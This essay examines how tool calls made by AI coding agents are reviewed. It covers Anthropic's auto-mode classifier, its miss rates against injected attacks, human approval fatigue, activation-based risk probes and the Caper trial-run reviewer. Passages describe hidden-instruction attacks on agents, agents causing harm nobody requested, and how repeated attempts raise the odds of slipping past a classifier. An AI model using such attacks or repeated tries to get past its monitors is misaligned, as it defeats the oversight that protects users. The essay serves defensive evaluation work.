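In a two-week trial, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, while Apollo kept others back for a second test. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% can't replace the 17%.

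Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference may not be due to auto mode, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

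A third comparison covered attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had hardly any successful attacks to prevent.

### How well people review calls

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to the August post. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only 20 of 10,000 calls were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. However, people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

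Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

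| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session. If a tester and auto mode had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode did alone.

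The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But the difference is so large that the result probably still holds for routine prompts.

The experiment tested attention rather than knowledge, because every swapped command was visibly dangerous and a tester who read it could have refused it. Reading a MAC address more carefully would not reveal the queued job. But a person at home might remember that the room with the heater is empty, and the classifier does not have that information unless someone provides it.

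Some companies have a person review particular kinds of call. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes three examples. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

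Leaving auto mode only for high-stakes calls keeps the number of prompts low enough for people to read them, and it fits Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. But users have to recognise those calls first. An engineer who doesn't know that `h-204` starts a production deployment has no reason to leave auto mode before triggering it.

### The objection that review is unpredictable

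When auto mode appeared, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against malicious instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature". A language model can give different verdicts on similar inputs, and nobody can prove in advance which attacks it will stop. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that auto mode's default rules allowed agents to install packages a project had already declared, on a day when attackers had compromised the widely used package LiteLLM.

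Unpredictability matters most if an agent can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Similar attempts probably tend to get similar verdicts, so the real figure should be lower. The calculation still shows why it makes sense for auto mode to return to manual approval after three blocks in a row.

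Anthropic argues that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable" because it is a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all permission checks. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The first group is large, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Willison is right that a classifier can't guarantee anything, so users should put whatever must never happen into fixed rules, which both Claude Code and Vibe apply before review. But a fixed rule, though predictable, can still lack the information needed to judge a call correctly. A rule that permits scene 7 lets the agent turn on the heater in the empty room every time, and sandboxing the agent doesn't prevent this because the heater is outside the sandbox.

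### Reading risk from the model's internal states

A reviewer could look for signs of risk inside the model that proposes the call instead of asking a second model. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried this with two openly available models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each action, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers in its internal layers. A sparse autoencoder broke these down into features that are easier to interpret, such as one connected with usernames and passwords. A simple classifier, called a probe, then used the features to predict whether the next call would be low, medium or high risk.

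The probe was right about 90.3% of calls for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. The results for each risk level are much less impressive:

| Actual risk | Correct for GPT-OSS | Correct for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 of 876 | 807 of 870 |
| Medium | 24 of 42 | 21 of 45 |
| High | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

Because most calls were low risk, a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The probe found most of the high-risk calls, which that program would have missed, but classified only about half of the medium-risk ones correctly.

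The probe also transferred badly to a different collection of tasks, where its predictions matched the labels in only 46.6% and 43.7% of cases. In one share-trading episode, it rated all five steps as high risk, including a lookup of order details. A version without the autoencoder was more accurate on familiar data but matched only slightly more than half of the labels on the new tasks.

Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk labels using keywords in the tools' names. A tool for sending email counts as high risk, one for writing a file as medium, and one for searching as low. The experiment therefore tests whether internal states predict the kind of tool a model is about to use, not whether they reveal harm that isn't apparent from the tool's name. Even a much better probe could find only what the model learned in training or received in its context, and the job waiting on the workstation is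 in neither.

### What a reviewer gains from facts

The earlier argument about identical calls also applies to reviewers. Let *p* be the share of harmful calls among all the situations that look the same to the reviewer. Careful reasoning can't reduce the error rate on those situations below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Giving the reviewer another fact can lower this limit by making it possible to tell some of the situations apart.

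Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this kind of review with shell commands. Their example is `make clean && make`, which usually deletes temporary build files and creates them again. What it deletes depends on instructions in a file called the Makefile, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but also removes the source code and its history in another.

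The researchers created 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also built a system, Caper, which tries out a command before deciding whether to keep its effects:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works and disconnects the container from the network.
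2. It runs the command and records what happens, including file changes and attempts to connect to other computers.
3. It gives a language model the conversation, the command and a short report of these effects.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The same model performed very differently depending on what it received:

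| Information for the reviewing model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model prevented much of the harm only by treating nearly every call as suspicious. Predictions didn't solve this, because it remained uncertain whether the predicted effects would occur. With the report, even a reviewer that received no conversation allowed harm in only 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no safe twins. In these tasks, evidence about effects helped more than extra conversation. This may not hold in cases like scene 7, where the user's wishes determine whether the effect is harmful.

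Wu and colleagues also ran the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code on the tasks. It blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The comparison isn't entirely fair to auto mode, because its classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the default model, and the researchers designed the tasks around the kind of harm their own system can observe.

A trial run can't solve the problem for the three example calls. If Caper tried `wake_on_lan` with the network disconnected, the report would show only an attempt to send a packet. With the network connected, the trial would wake the workstation, and restoring the container wouldn't recover the overwritten files. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Caper can't undo effects outside its container. Caper also reviews only shell commands.

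### Reviewing the three example calls

For calls like these, the client has to obtain the facts without making the call. The reviewer would need the following:

| Call | What the reviewer has at first | Fact that could change the verdict | Where the client could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wake_on_lan(mac)` | A request for a file and a MAC address | The workstation has an unfinished job that will overwrite shared files | A record of queued jobs on another computer |
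| `activate_scene(7)` | A request to prepare the house for the evening and a scene number | The scene turns on a heater, and the room is empty | The list of scenes and a motion sensor |
| `trigger_webhook("h-204")` | A request to test a webhook and an identifier | The webhook starts a production deployment | The webhook's stored address and the deployment system's settings |

With only the information in the second column, auto mode would probably allow the first two calls, since each is a natural step towards what the user asked for. Its decision on the webhook call is harder to predict, because the default rules block production deployments but nothing the classifier receives identifies this call as one. A stricter reviewer could block all three calls, but it would also block them when they are harmless.

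Auto mode's classifier blocks a command that would delete everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable, such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`, if the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can then repeat the command with the actual path written out. A similar rule could block `trigger_webhook("h-204")` until the client had looked up the destination. This would prevent guessing but add a step for every unfamiliar identifier.

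Users can also describe their systems to auto mode in advance, in ordinary language. A company could write that `h-204` starts a production deployment, and the classifier could then apply its existing rule. The description would go out of date if someone redirected the webhook, so this approach suits facts that rarely change.

For scene 7, the client needs current information. Claude Code lets users add a small program that runs after a tool call and passes a note to the classifier. If the agent first looked up the scene, the program could check the response and note that the scene includes a heater and that the motion sensor has detected nobody for an hour. The classifier would receive this note even though it doesn't receive the tool's result. The program should build the note from a few fixed fields, because copying the whole response would let an attacker's text reach the classifier.

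The facts could also lead a reviewer to allow a call they would otherwise block. When a sensor shows that a room is empty, a reviewer might reasonably block a call to turn on the heater there, but not if the user has just written that they will be home in ten minutes and want the room warm.

The sleeping workstation remains the hardest case. If its job scheduler keeps a copy of the queue on a server, the client can show the reviewer that a job will resume when the machine wakes and which files it will overwrite. The reviewer could then ask the user to postpone the job or get the file from somewhere else. Without that copy, only the colleague who queued the job may be able to warn the user, and the call does not identify that colleague.
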